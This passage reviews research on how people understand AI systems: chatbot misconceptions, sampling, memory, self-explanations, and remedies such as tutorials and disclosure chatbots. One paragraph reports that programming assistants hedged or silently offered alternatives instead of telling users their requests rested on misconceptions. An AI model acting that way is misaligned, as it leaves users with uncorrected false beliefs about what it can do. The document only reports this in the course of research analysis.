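Users do sometimes ask what a system has learned, most often after it has visibly gone wrong. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) ran three online experiments with 769 people and a prototype system that recognised emotions in faces. Participants could see examples of its training data. In some versions, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black, so the system could learn to predict emotion from race.

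When the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most participants reported no bias. They became suspicious mainly when the system did worse on Black faces than on white ones. *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Penn State's account of the research, quotes Chen's conclusion that people who see biased results ignore the training data and judge by them instead.

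These participants missed the problem even though they had the relevant evidence in front of them and a question that pointed towards it. They may not have known that a system can learn any pattern that separates its categories, including one that nobody intended. Some may also have noticed the pattern but not thought it would lead to unequal treatment, which is what the researchers asked about.

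In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, particularly when all the unhappy faces were Black. People seem to examine training data more critically when the data portray their own group negatively. They may have more to lose from the system's mistakes, or they may have learned from experience what to look for.

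The novices in the study by Cinca and colleagues asked questions for other reasons. Many saw a table that showed only which categories a model had confused, and wanted to know why it had made those mistakes. Some were puzzled when the software chose different features from the ones they expected to matter. Three looked for information outside the tutorial, one of them because something was not working. One participant became suspicious because everything seemed too easy, and her question, "what are they not telling me?", gave the study its title. She was wondering about machine learning in general rather than what her own model had learned.

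In each of these cases, something contradicted what the person expected. A shortcut that keeps giving the right answers does not contradict expectations, and its few mistakes may look unremarkable. Researchers who study how well people find shortcuts often have to prompt them to suspect one. In a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about wolves and snow in the instructions before marking suspicious concepts in an image classifier. This can test whether people recognise a shortcut when they are looking for one, but not whether they would look without being prompted.

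Non-experts can do well at that easier task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed people without machine learning expertise the words that their religion classifier relied on, and asked which ones it should ignore. After three rounds of deletions, which took about 11 minutes, the classifiers did much better on the websites, which the participants had never seen. But they had a list of words that made the shortcut visible. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of the same discussions, in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes and did not notice what was wrong with the data.

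## What people assume about chatbots and where they get it

Users can ask a chatbot where its last answer came from, which the sheep farmer can't do with her classifier. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside a web browser. None of them asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data, though they had beliefs about both.

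Beliefs about chatbots now affect many people. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 42% use them to search for information. Chatbots are also what people most often think of first when they hear "AI". In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of 5,119 adults named chatbots, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction and 3% for search engines.

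### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), developers then fine-tune the model, adjusting its numbers further with example answers and people's ratings of its output. They also put it inside a product, which may supply hidden instructions, web search, other tools and stored notes about the user. The model's numbers do not change while people are using it.

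For each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the product picks one. Many products pick partly at random, with a setting called temperature, T, that controls how adventurous the choice is. If the model gives token i the probability qᵢ, the chance of picking it is:

pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σ qⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the farmer asks for a lamb's name, and the model gives Daisy a probability of 50%, Clover 30% and Bramble 20%. With T at 1, two identical requests return the same name 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). With T at 0.5, the probability of Daisy rises to 66%, and the two names match about half the time. As T approaches 0, the probability of Daisy approaches 100%.

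Many of the Copilot users believed they would get the same answer if they repeated a question later and Copilot's sources had not changed. This kind of random choice can change the answer even if the sources stay the same.

### A database, a script or a search engine

Most people know what chatbots do, but fewer know how they work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. In it, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Since 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot, many of these answers were probably guesses.

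The belief that a language model looks up its answers in a database is wrong. It has no table of ready answers, although it can reproduce some well-known passages word for word. The belief that chatbots follow a script is wrong for ChatGPT but correct for Dewey, a parenting chatbot that matches questions to answers that staff have checked. Someone who assumed ChatGPT worked like Dewey would therefore be mistaken.

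Among the Copilot users, the most common belief was that the chatbot works like a search engine, running a web search and summarising the results. Seymour and colleagues note that this is close to the truth, because Copilot bases its answers on Bing search results. It also displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", so participants could have picked up the idea from the screen.

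Whether other chatbots search the web before answering depends on the product and the question. Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search* explains that a chatbot may split a query into several searches and combine the results, or answer from what it learned in training without searching. A user who assumes that a chatbot always searches will sometimes think an answer came from web sources when it didn't.

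People who thought of Copilot as a search engine also assumed it worked the way they believed search engines do. Most agreed that it chose information by popularity, but they defined popularity differently, such as by a page's rank in Google, the number of clicks it gets or how often a fact appears across sources. One thought that Copilot learned which answers other users had liked. Many suspected that advertisers could pay for a place in the answers. To check an answer, they often used a search engine, which could lead them back to the pages Copilot had used.

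Participants trusted links to sources almost regardless of where they led, and often did not open them. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a link reliable because it seemed to come from a health service. When the interviewer asked what the website was about, the participant found that it taught people how to talk to someone in distress, using "sage and thyme" as a memory aid. Such mismatches also occur outside Copilot. Popular Science cites research from May 2026 in which 11% of results from Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the sources they cited.

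Participants' beliefs also shaped how they wrote requests, and their methods often conflicted. Some wrote long requests because they expected more detail to produce more detailed answers. Others kept requests short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. They had learned these methods through trial and error and from friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the company. When an answer was poor, they often blamed their own wording, much as Facebook users had blamed missing posts on scrolling too fast. This explanation is sometimes correct, but it can account for any failure, so it gives users no reason to doubt their idea of how the system works.

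These 20 people were mostly young women at one university, so the study is better at showing how such beliefs fit together than how common they are.

### Thinking, knowing and feeling

People also describe chatbots as if they had minds. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and fell back on words such as "thinking" and "reading". As with explanations of self-driving cars, people may use such language for convenience without believing it literally.

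In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 4.60 for "cognitive" capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, 1.75 for "emotional" capacities, which included having intentions and free will, and 1.12 for bodily capacities. Most participants evidently did not think of a language model as a person, though they credited it with some human mental abilities.

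### What a chatbot remembers

Whether a chatbot learns from each conversation depends on what "learns" means. Lin distinguishes three places where a product can hold information:

| Where | What it holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's numbers | A compressed and imperfect record of patterns in the training data | When developers train the model |
| The context | The current conversation, plus any documents or search results added to it | With every message |
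| The product's storage | Logs, user profiles and saved notes | When the product saves or deletes something |

The belief that a chatbot "learns from me" is wrong about the model during a conversation, but right about some products and possibly right about a future model. If a farmer mentions on Monday that her flock has foot rot, the chatbot can use this for the rest of the conversation because it is in the context. In a new conversation on Tuesday, it can use the information only if the product saved it and adds it to the new context. The model's parameters are the same on both days. But if the company keeps Monday's conversation and later trains on it, the next model may learn something from it.

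Users who are told little about how a chatbot works do not always invent an explanation. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that interviewees from all kinds of backgrounds admitted having no clear idea of how chatbot memory works. One was unsure whether there was a memory function, and even an AI researcher had never used it. Another wrongly believed the feature was for uploading documents. This willingness to admit ignorance may hold only when an interviewer asks people directly about a feature they have barely noticed.

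Agents give users more to guess about. Sanchez and colleagues point out that these systems adapt and act for the user across files, applications and the web, so a user also needs to know what an agent can reach and change. Talking with a chatbot may not be enough to correct a wrong guess about it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched programming conversations for requests that seemed to rest on a misconception about how the chatbot worked or what it could do. The models explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. Sometimes they hedged or offered a different solution without explaining why, and a user who gets a plausible answer has little reason to notice that she asked for something impossible. The researchers had to infer beliefs from the wording of requests, and they expect newer models to respond differently.

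### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, argues that popular claims about language models usually take something true and treat it as the whole story.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| They are just autocomplete. | Their basic training is to predict the next token. | Fine-tuning changes what they predict, and with tools their predictions can control actions. |
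| They give the average of the internet. | Default settings often produce bland text. | Other requests, settings or search methods can produce unusual results. |
| They only memorise their training data. | They can reproduce some passages. | Most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing. | The model's numbers stay fixed during use. | The product may store information separately. |
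| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core. | Some products also have separate filters. | Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge. |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing. | They can do many tasks without a humanlike mind. | Being able to do a task is different from having beliefs or feelings. |

The first correction holds up well. Lin's evidence includes GeneGPT, a system that answers genetics questions by consulting online databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored at most 0.44. The experiment is old for this field, but agents that edit files and use the web now show the same thing in everyday use. The lamb example shows what is wrong with the second misconception, because the names Daisy, Clover and Bramble have no average. A product that always answers "Daisy" does so because of how it picks from the probabilities.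 Users of an ordinary chat app usually cannot change the temperature setting to see this for themselves.

Lin's own example complicates the fifth correction. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model whose numbers anyone can download. Its censorship of political topics comes partly from those numbers and partly from filters on the company's app. Independent groups have removed much of the censorship by training the model further or editing its numbers, while largely preserving its other abilities. People with access to the model can therefore undo some of the effects of fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning is not a separate layer that can be detached.

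On the sixth, Lin claims more than the argument supports. The paper states that language models have no humanlike understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but concludes that its framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency. The earlier statement is therefore an assumption.

Lin also finds these misconceptions in publishers' rules on AI, but sometimes reads the rules too strictly. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI will probably have access to what they enter. Lin's objection that this ignores differences between products is technically fair, but the warning is sound advice for people using a company's public chatbot.

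The list comes from public and academic debate, not from a count of what users believe. The search-engine belief appears only in passing, although it was the most common one among the Copilot users. The idea of a neutral core under a filter seems more common among people who already know what fine-tuning is.

### The same nonsense, read differently

People's existing beliefs affect how they interpret a chatbot's failures. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and encounter answers that made no sense. Those with a background in computer science or regular experience with language models saw these answers as errors, while novices thought the model was doing something of its own accord. A system that had seemed polite and soothing could suddenly seem alien, or like a potentially hostile person.

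An experienced user can recognise nonsense as an error and keep her idea of the system intact. A novice has no category for this kind of malfunction, so she has to explain the nonsense as behaviour, and the easiest explanation is that someone is doing it. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, similarly interpret the finding as a sign that novices lack a mental model that can absorb the failure. But calling the nonsense an error doesn't explain much either, since it doesn't help a user predict when the next one will come. ChatGPT 3.5 is also several generations old, and newer systems may more often give answers that are wrong but sensible, which a novice would find less alarming and be less likely to notice.

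A chatbot's response after a failure may also matter. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates' ChatGPT histories, covering December 2022 to January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. Replies in which it stated a limitation and declined the task were linked to at least as large a drop in engagement as outright errors. These are correlations in a small group, but they suggest that the messages most informative about a system's limits may also drive users away.

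### Five minutes of video

Chen and colleagues tested whether public messages about AI affect what people believe by randomly assigning their 470 participants to watch one of three short videos or none. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and passage on learning from data.

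| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings even for capacities it never mentioned, so its viewers must have drawn further conclusions themselves. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change these ratings. Perhaps people who saw no video already thought of language models much as those videos presented them.

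Taken together, the videos made people more confident in their answers. Viewers rated their confidence at 4.95 on average, compared with 4.47 for people who saw no video, even though the videos described the same technology quite differently. The tool and machine videos also raised AI self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can get a language model to do what they want. Viewers rated this at 5.39 and 5.15 respectively, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video, although they had not practised.

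Nine months later, in August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and found that the companion video had the same effect. This time participants also answered eight two-choice factual questions after reading responses from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One stated that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

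People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Agreement fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones, and the drop was largest among people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of chatbots as machines helps people stay alert. It may, but half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them did not necessarily make people more accurate. Using Theta also weakened some of the videos' effects. Viewers of the companion and tool videos gave lower cognitive ratings if they had completed the questions first than if they had not yet seen Theta's responses.

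The experiment measured beliefs within minutes of a single message, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts or what happens to people who hear competing messages for years.

### Higher expectations, same model

Companies also tell users how good a particular model is. In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT and Claude models. They first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the page for the model they would use, another third saw a better model's page ("oversold"), and the rest saw a weaker model's page ("undersold").

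Before using the model, participants who had read a page overselling it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read a page underselling it rated it at 4.79. Both groups then used it to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of letters. Afterwards their ratings were closer, but a gap remained. The pages affected frequent chatbot users no less than other participants.

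The quality of the work depended on the model people used, not the one they thought they were using. But on the last task, inventing phrases, the page seemed to change how they worked. Participants whose page oversold the model sent more and shorter messages, mostly orders, and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording. Those whose page undersold it worked with it more collaboratively. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so this may be due to the open-ended task or to the time participants had already spent with the model.

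Morabito and colleagues also measured self-efficacy by asking participants eight questions, before and after each task, about how capable they felt of doing it with the model. The answers mix domain self-efficacy with AI self-efficacy, since someone could feel more capable because of her own ideas or because of the model's. The table shows how strongly three things predicted the change in a participant's ratings of the model. A value of 0.5 means someone one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed her rating by half a standard deviation more.

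| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Change in self-efficacy | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

All the values except those for quality were statistically significant. People who felt more capable afterward thought better of the model, but their self-efficacy correlated only weakly with how well they had done (0.21).

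The title claims more than this analysis can show, because the analysis explains changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves. Suppose one person starts at 5.5 and another at 4.8, and both end at 5.0. They now hold the same opinion, but one rating fell and the other rose because the page had led them to start at different points. The measure of quality was also rough. GPT-5 marked the work, and its marks agreed only weakly with those of human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with one another. This noise makes any real link between quality and ratings harder to detect. There is better evidence that a description can change people's opinion of a model, and that doing three tasks with the model does not entirely undo the change.

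### Asking the system to explain itself

People can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and they usually get a fluent reply. Earlier research found that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They could still be useful if they helped people predict what it would answer next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

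The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They then made the prediction again, this time also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
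| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people understand the model. With the explanations, the volunteers made only about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance, but their confidence rose by more than a full point. Some of that rise may come from having already considered the question, since everyone saw the explanation second.

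Their written reasons show the rules of thumb they used. Without an explanation, many assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer, which worked well when the new question was nearly the same as the old one. When they had an explanation, they looked for a principle they could apply to the new question. One had read that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch.

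This method failed when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. A volunteer who read that something was possible "if all conditions align" could not tell whether GPT-4 would still call it possible when the conditions changed. At other times a convincing detail led people away from a correct first guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's next answer.

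## What corrects a wrong mental model

GPT-4's explanations of its own answers made people more confident but hardly improved their predictions, so giving users more information does not necessarily correct their beliefs. Whether a remedy works depends largely on which step in users' reasoning it changes.

Several things could help the farmer who thinks her classifier relies on tails. A teacher could explain how classifiers learn from photographs, giving her mental model structure it lacks. A chart explaining the classifier's decisions could come with a warning about what it doesn't show. A heat map could show her that the classifier, unlike her, relies on grass. She could also test her belief by photographing a sheep on a road. Researchers have tried versions of all these remedies, and some have failed.

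### Teaching users how a system works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio to use for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, say what was wrong with them, or tell the system to prefer or avoid descriptions such as "garage rock". Only one participant reported any familiarity with computer science.

All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how the system works, including how it decides that two artists are similar, what it measures in a sound file and where it finds its descriptive words. Someone who knows how the system weighs words can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than a common word such as "oldies".

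The researchers tested people's mental models with six questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more music like the Beatles, and offered four actions that might achieve it. The total score was:

Σ correctnessᵢ · confidenceᵢ

Correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence ran from 1 to 4, depending on how many options the person felt able to rule out. Scores could range from −24, for someone who was always sure and always wrong, to 24.

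People who had the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first day and the fifth. Judging from the published tests, the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations on the first day and nearly 1 on the fifth. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so using the radio did not noticeably teach people how it worked.

People who had not had the longer tutorial became more confident over the five days, but the gap in understanding between the two groups remained. On the first day, they rated their certainty about how the system chose songs at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had had the longer tutorial. By the fifth day, the ratings were almost equal, at 5.25 and 5.3.

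The longer tutorial did not make people significantly more satisfied with their playlists. Kulesza and colleagues instead emphasise that people whose scores improved most over the five days found adjusting the system more worthwhile and tended to be more satisfied, though the link with satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Improvement explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in either rating. It is also unclear whether improvement led to the higher ratings, because people may have learned more when their adjustments were already working.

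The researchers also measured computer self-efficacy, which is broader than AI self-efficacy and means people's confidence that they could get a job done with unfamiliar software. It rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the longer tutorial and for 16 of the other 32. The 22 of 30 differed significantly from an even split, but comparing the two groups directly gives a weaker result (p ≈ 0.06). The extra detail does not seem to have overwhelmed anyone, since the groups reported similar mental effort and frustration.

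A radio that works through named artists and descriptive words is fairly easy to explain. The farmer's classifier is harder to explain, because her teacher would have to test it before telling her which pattern it had learned.

Some explanations need only a sentence or two. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (2025), Hein, Ullrich and colleagues showed 293 people, mostly students, mock-ups of a weather app and a sleep tracker. One group read a short text about how the app reached its result, another saw graphs meant to convey the same information, and a third saw neither. For the weather app, the text stated by how many degrees the real temperature might differ from the forecast, and the graph marked the possible range around the forecast line.

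People who read the text understood the apps better than people who saw the graphs, and they also felt they understood them better. They were more satisfied with the explanations too, although the researchers had expected people to prefer graphs. However, the test of understanding was a single multiple-choice question for each app, and the answers were written descriptions, which may have given an advantage to people who had just read one.

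### Saying what an explanation cannot show

The nine people who misread charts about a credit applicant mostly kept their misreadings when they saw more charts. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that tells users when their question is about something a chart cannot show. It compares each question with a prepared description of what the chart conveys, how the explanation method works and which conclusions it cannot support.

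Suppose the applicant with eight loans is looking at her feature importance chart and asks whether a ninth would help. The chatbot would first explain that the bar for loans shows how much they contribute to her current score, not what another loan would do. It would then give her an ICE curve, which shows how her predicted score would change with another loan.

The researchers tested the chatbot online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. About half worked with feature importance charts and the rest with ICE curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

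- **Explanation only:** people saw the chart and a brief note about what it conveys.
- **Disclosure:** a chatbot also told people when the chart could not answer their question, and why, but offered no other explanation.
- **Navigator:** the chatbot did the same and then showed a second explanation that could answer the question.

People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The chart gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

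| Correct answers | Explanation only | Disclosure | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the answerable questions, the Navigator groups also did better than people who saw only the explanation. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would have lowered their scores on those questions, so that habit alone probably doesn't explain their improvement on the unanswerable ones.

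People given only the disclosure still got about half of the unanswerable questions wrong for feature importance and almost two-thirds wrong for ICE. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi think this is because the disclosure rejects an inference without answering the question behind it. Someone who learns that a steep ICE curve does not make a feature important still wants to know which feature is. A second explanation answers that question, and the contrast between the two makes the purpose of the first clearer. Research on misconceptions supports this account, since texts that reject a mistaken belief work better when they also explain the correct alternative.

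The experiment cannot show how much of the Navigator's benefit depends on disclosure, because no group saw a second explanation without disclosure. The researchers left that condition out because it had failed in their nine interviews.

Extra time is a more likely explanation for some of the gap between the chatbot groups and the others. People who saw only the explanation averaged 10.1 minutes on the study, compared with 15.7 for the disclosure group and 16.2 for the Navigator group. The half-minute difference can hardly explain the Navigator's advantage over disclosure.

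### Showing that the system decides differently

People who assume that a system makes decisions the way they do may change their minds when they see that it doesn't. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on this, but the participants mainly changed their view of their own ability.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents were asked to predict the asking prices of four flats. They could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI system without seeing its answer. About half of the agents first saw plots of how the system's predictions depended on each of eight features, such as living space and year of construction. The second experiment asked people who worked in finance and insurance to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. Overconfidence here is the share of cases people expected to get right minus the share they got right.

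| | Agents, no explanation | Agents, explanation | Finance workers, no explanation | Finance workers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 43.3 | 29.3 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Cases handed to the system | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |

Without an explanation, the agents expected about 54% of their predictions to fall within 10% of the asking price, but only about 11% did. Those who saw the plots lowered their expectations and let the system price more of the flats. The average error across the agents' and the system's predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. If the system had priced every flat, the average error would have been about €114,000.

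The second experiment suggests why confidence fell. Confidence dropped mainly among the finance workers who rated the system's way of predicting as unlike their own, and barely changed among the rest. This fits the idea that a visible difference makes people doubt their own method. But the researchers did not vary how similar the system was, so people who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to report a difference.

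The agents learned something about their own limits from the plots, but they got no better at guessing which price the system would predict, and their beliefs about how it weighed the features did not change.

The explanation also lowered the finance workers' confidence on loans that people handled well. People in an earlier test had predicted 80.5% of these loans correctly, but the finance workers' confidence averaged only 69.8% without an explanation and 66.2% with one. Confidence fell more on the harder loans, from 67.5% to 61.0%, so it became a somewhat better guide to which loans to hand over.

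Explanations can also correct a specific belief about a system. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put an experimental car on a closed course with an experienced safety driver. They had modified the neural network that plans the car's movements so that a screen could show which familiar situations it recognised, such as "Close to another vehicle". Three of the driver's beliefs turned out to be wrong:

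- **The drop-off zone.** The car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off pedestrians, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The screen indicated that the car was reacting to nearby parked vehicles. When the driver moved it away from them, it drove on.
- **The traffic cone.** The car braked beside a cone, which the driver blamed. The screen indicated that it was approaching a stopped vehicle, although none was there. The team removed the cone, and the car braked in the same place.
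- **The cyclist.** The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the screen put the probability that one was nearby at less than 1%. The driver began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen paths that would have hit him. A separate safety system had stopped the car.

Every test with the cyclist had ended well, so the driver could not have discovered the problem by counting successes.

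The researchers then showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw the car's explanations, and half saw only a statement that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone rated their agreement with the driver's original belief from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

That is a large difference, but the task was easy because someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle has an obvious reason to doubt that it braked for the cone. Kenny and colleagues did not ask these people to predict what the car would do next. The on-screen labels were also unreliable. In tests on recorded driving, the situations the network reported were present only 23% of the time on average. The driver's beliefs are more convincing as examples because the team checked them by moving the car, removing the cone and analysing the planner.

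A system can also point out differences while someone is teaching it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a sudoku-like puzzle with tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. On each of up to 25 turns, the teacher placed three tokens and described the intended lesson in at most ten words. The robot could not read the description and learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they all differed, so three blue tokens taught it "blue".

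A language model compared each teacher's description with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts that the robot learned) / (all concepts that the robot learned)

The mismatch was 1 if the robot learned nothing, and it would also be 1 for someone who meant to teach "large" but placed three small tokens. The paper is less clear about partial successes. In one of its examples, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours, but only the colours all differ. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, while its formula gives 0, because the robot learned nothing unintended.

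One group received feedback based on the average mismatch so far, another was told only whether the robot had learned something on the last turn, and a third received no such feedback.

| | Mismatch feedback | Whether the robot learned | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts taught, as a share of the maximum | 80.9% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns", from 1 to 5 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
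| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

Mismatch feedback clearly beat no feedback. Its advantage over the simpler feedback barely reached significance in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

Richter and colleagues conclude that the feedback improved people's understanding as well as their teaching, because these teachers taught more concepts as the session went on. But the teachers reported no better understanding. Perhaps the feedback mainly stopped them from repeating accidental successes. With the simpler feedback, someone who meant to teach "large" but taught "small" would be praised, and might repeat the mistake.

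### Getting users to test their beliefs

People often become less confident that they understand a system when they have to explain it or see their test results. This can make them more cautious, but it does not give them a better understanding of the system. In two experiments, people could look for faults or patterns themselves.

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) hoped that finding a system's mistakes would teach people when to rely on it. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw the system's answer with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and could then change their own. The system was right on 80% of the reviews.

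Between two sets of ten reviews, three groups did a debugging exercise with eight other reviews. They decided whether the system was right, corrected the highlights where they thought it was needed, and then saw what they had missed. A control group judged the same number of reviews without feedback.

The exercise did not improve people's estimates of how well the system performed. Across all groups, people thought it had been right on 5.8 of the ten reviews both before and after the middle part of the session, although the true number was 8. Among those who did the exercise, final accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Not all of these changes were statistically significant, and tiredness may have contributed, since the session averaged about 51 minutes instead of the 30 the researchers had estimated.

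The exercise may have misled people about how accurate the system was. The researchers wanted them to see both good and bad advice, so the system was right on only four of the eight reviews. Someone who took those reviews as typical would trust the system less than it deserved. He, Bharos and Gadiraju suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early made people rely on it less, and the fall in reliance was most noticeable in the group that saw the worst examples first. But they found no significant difference between the three orders they tried.

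Another problem is that the researchers prepared the "correct" highlights using guidelines that help people spot fake reviews, so participants were practising what a person should look at rather than finding out what the system looks at.

Letting people control the explanations did not help much either. In some earlier experiments, people understood a system better when they could adjust its explanations, but the adjustable versions often also gave them more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues separated the effect of control from that of information in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). They gave 64 students in technical subjects 30 minutes to work out which of five features, A to E, affected a classifier's answer. Everyone could generate as many counterfactual explanations as they liked.

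One group used fixed settings for how readily each feature changed. For another, the system varied these settings at random. The third group controlled them with sliders and could stop a feature from changing at all. For example, a student who suspected that D was irrelevant could exclude it and see whether the system still found ways to reverse the answer.

The three groups understood the classifier about equally well, judging by their answers to questions about which features mattered and how it would classify new cases. People with fixed settings felt they understood it best, and those with the sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it suggests that some of the gains in earlier studies came from extra information rather than control. Kölmel and colleagues point out that sliders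 are useful mainly to people who already have a hypothesis to test.

The driver of the self-driving car had a starting point, because the screen had suggested a rival to the belief about the cone, and taking the cone away could show which was right. The students had no such starting point, because the researchers had deliberately removed familiar meaning from the features. Their experiment shows how people form a mental model from nothing, but it is weaker evidence about how they correct an existing one. A farmer who has never suspected that the grass matters could play with sliders for half an hour without trying the one change that would prove her wrong. By contrast, explanations that highlighted the snow led most of the students in the wolf and husky experiment to mention it.

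Giving users more control may also conflict with keeping explanations manageable. Kölmel and colleagues cite design principles published by Kulesza and others in 2015, under which explanations should be sound and complete but not overwhelming. An explanation is sound if it is true to how the system works, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. The sliders made the explanations more flexible, but the students also had to learn how to use them.

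### Preparation and lasting effects

Much of the work these remedies require falls to the people who provide them. A researcher had to teach the radio users in person. For the Explanation Navigator, researchers had to list the conclusions that each chart cannot support, based partly on mistakes from their interviews. The self-driving car needed at least 500,000 training examples labeled with the situations they showed. A company that does not know what its users wrongly believe would have trouble preparing any of these remedies.

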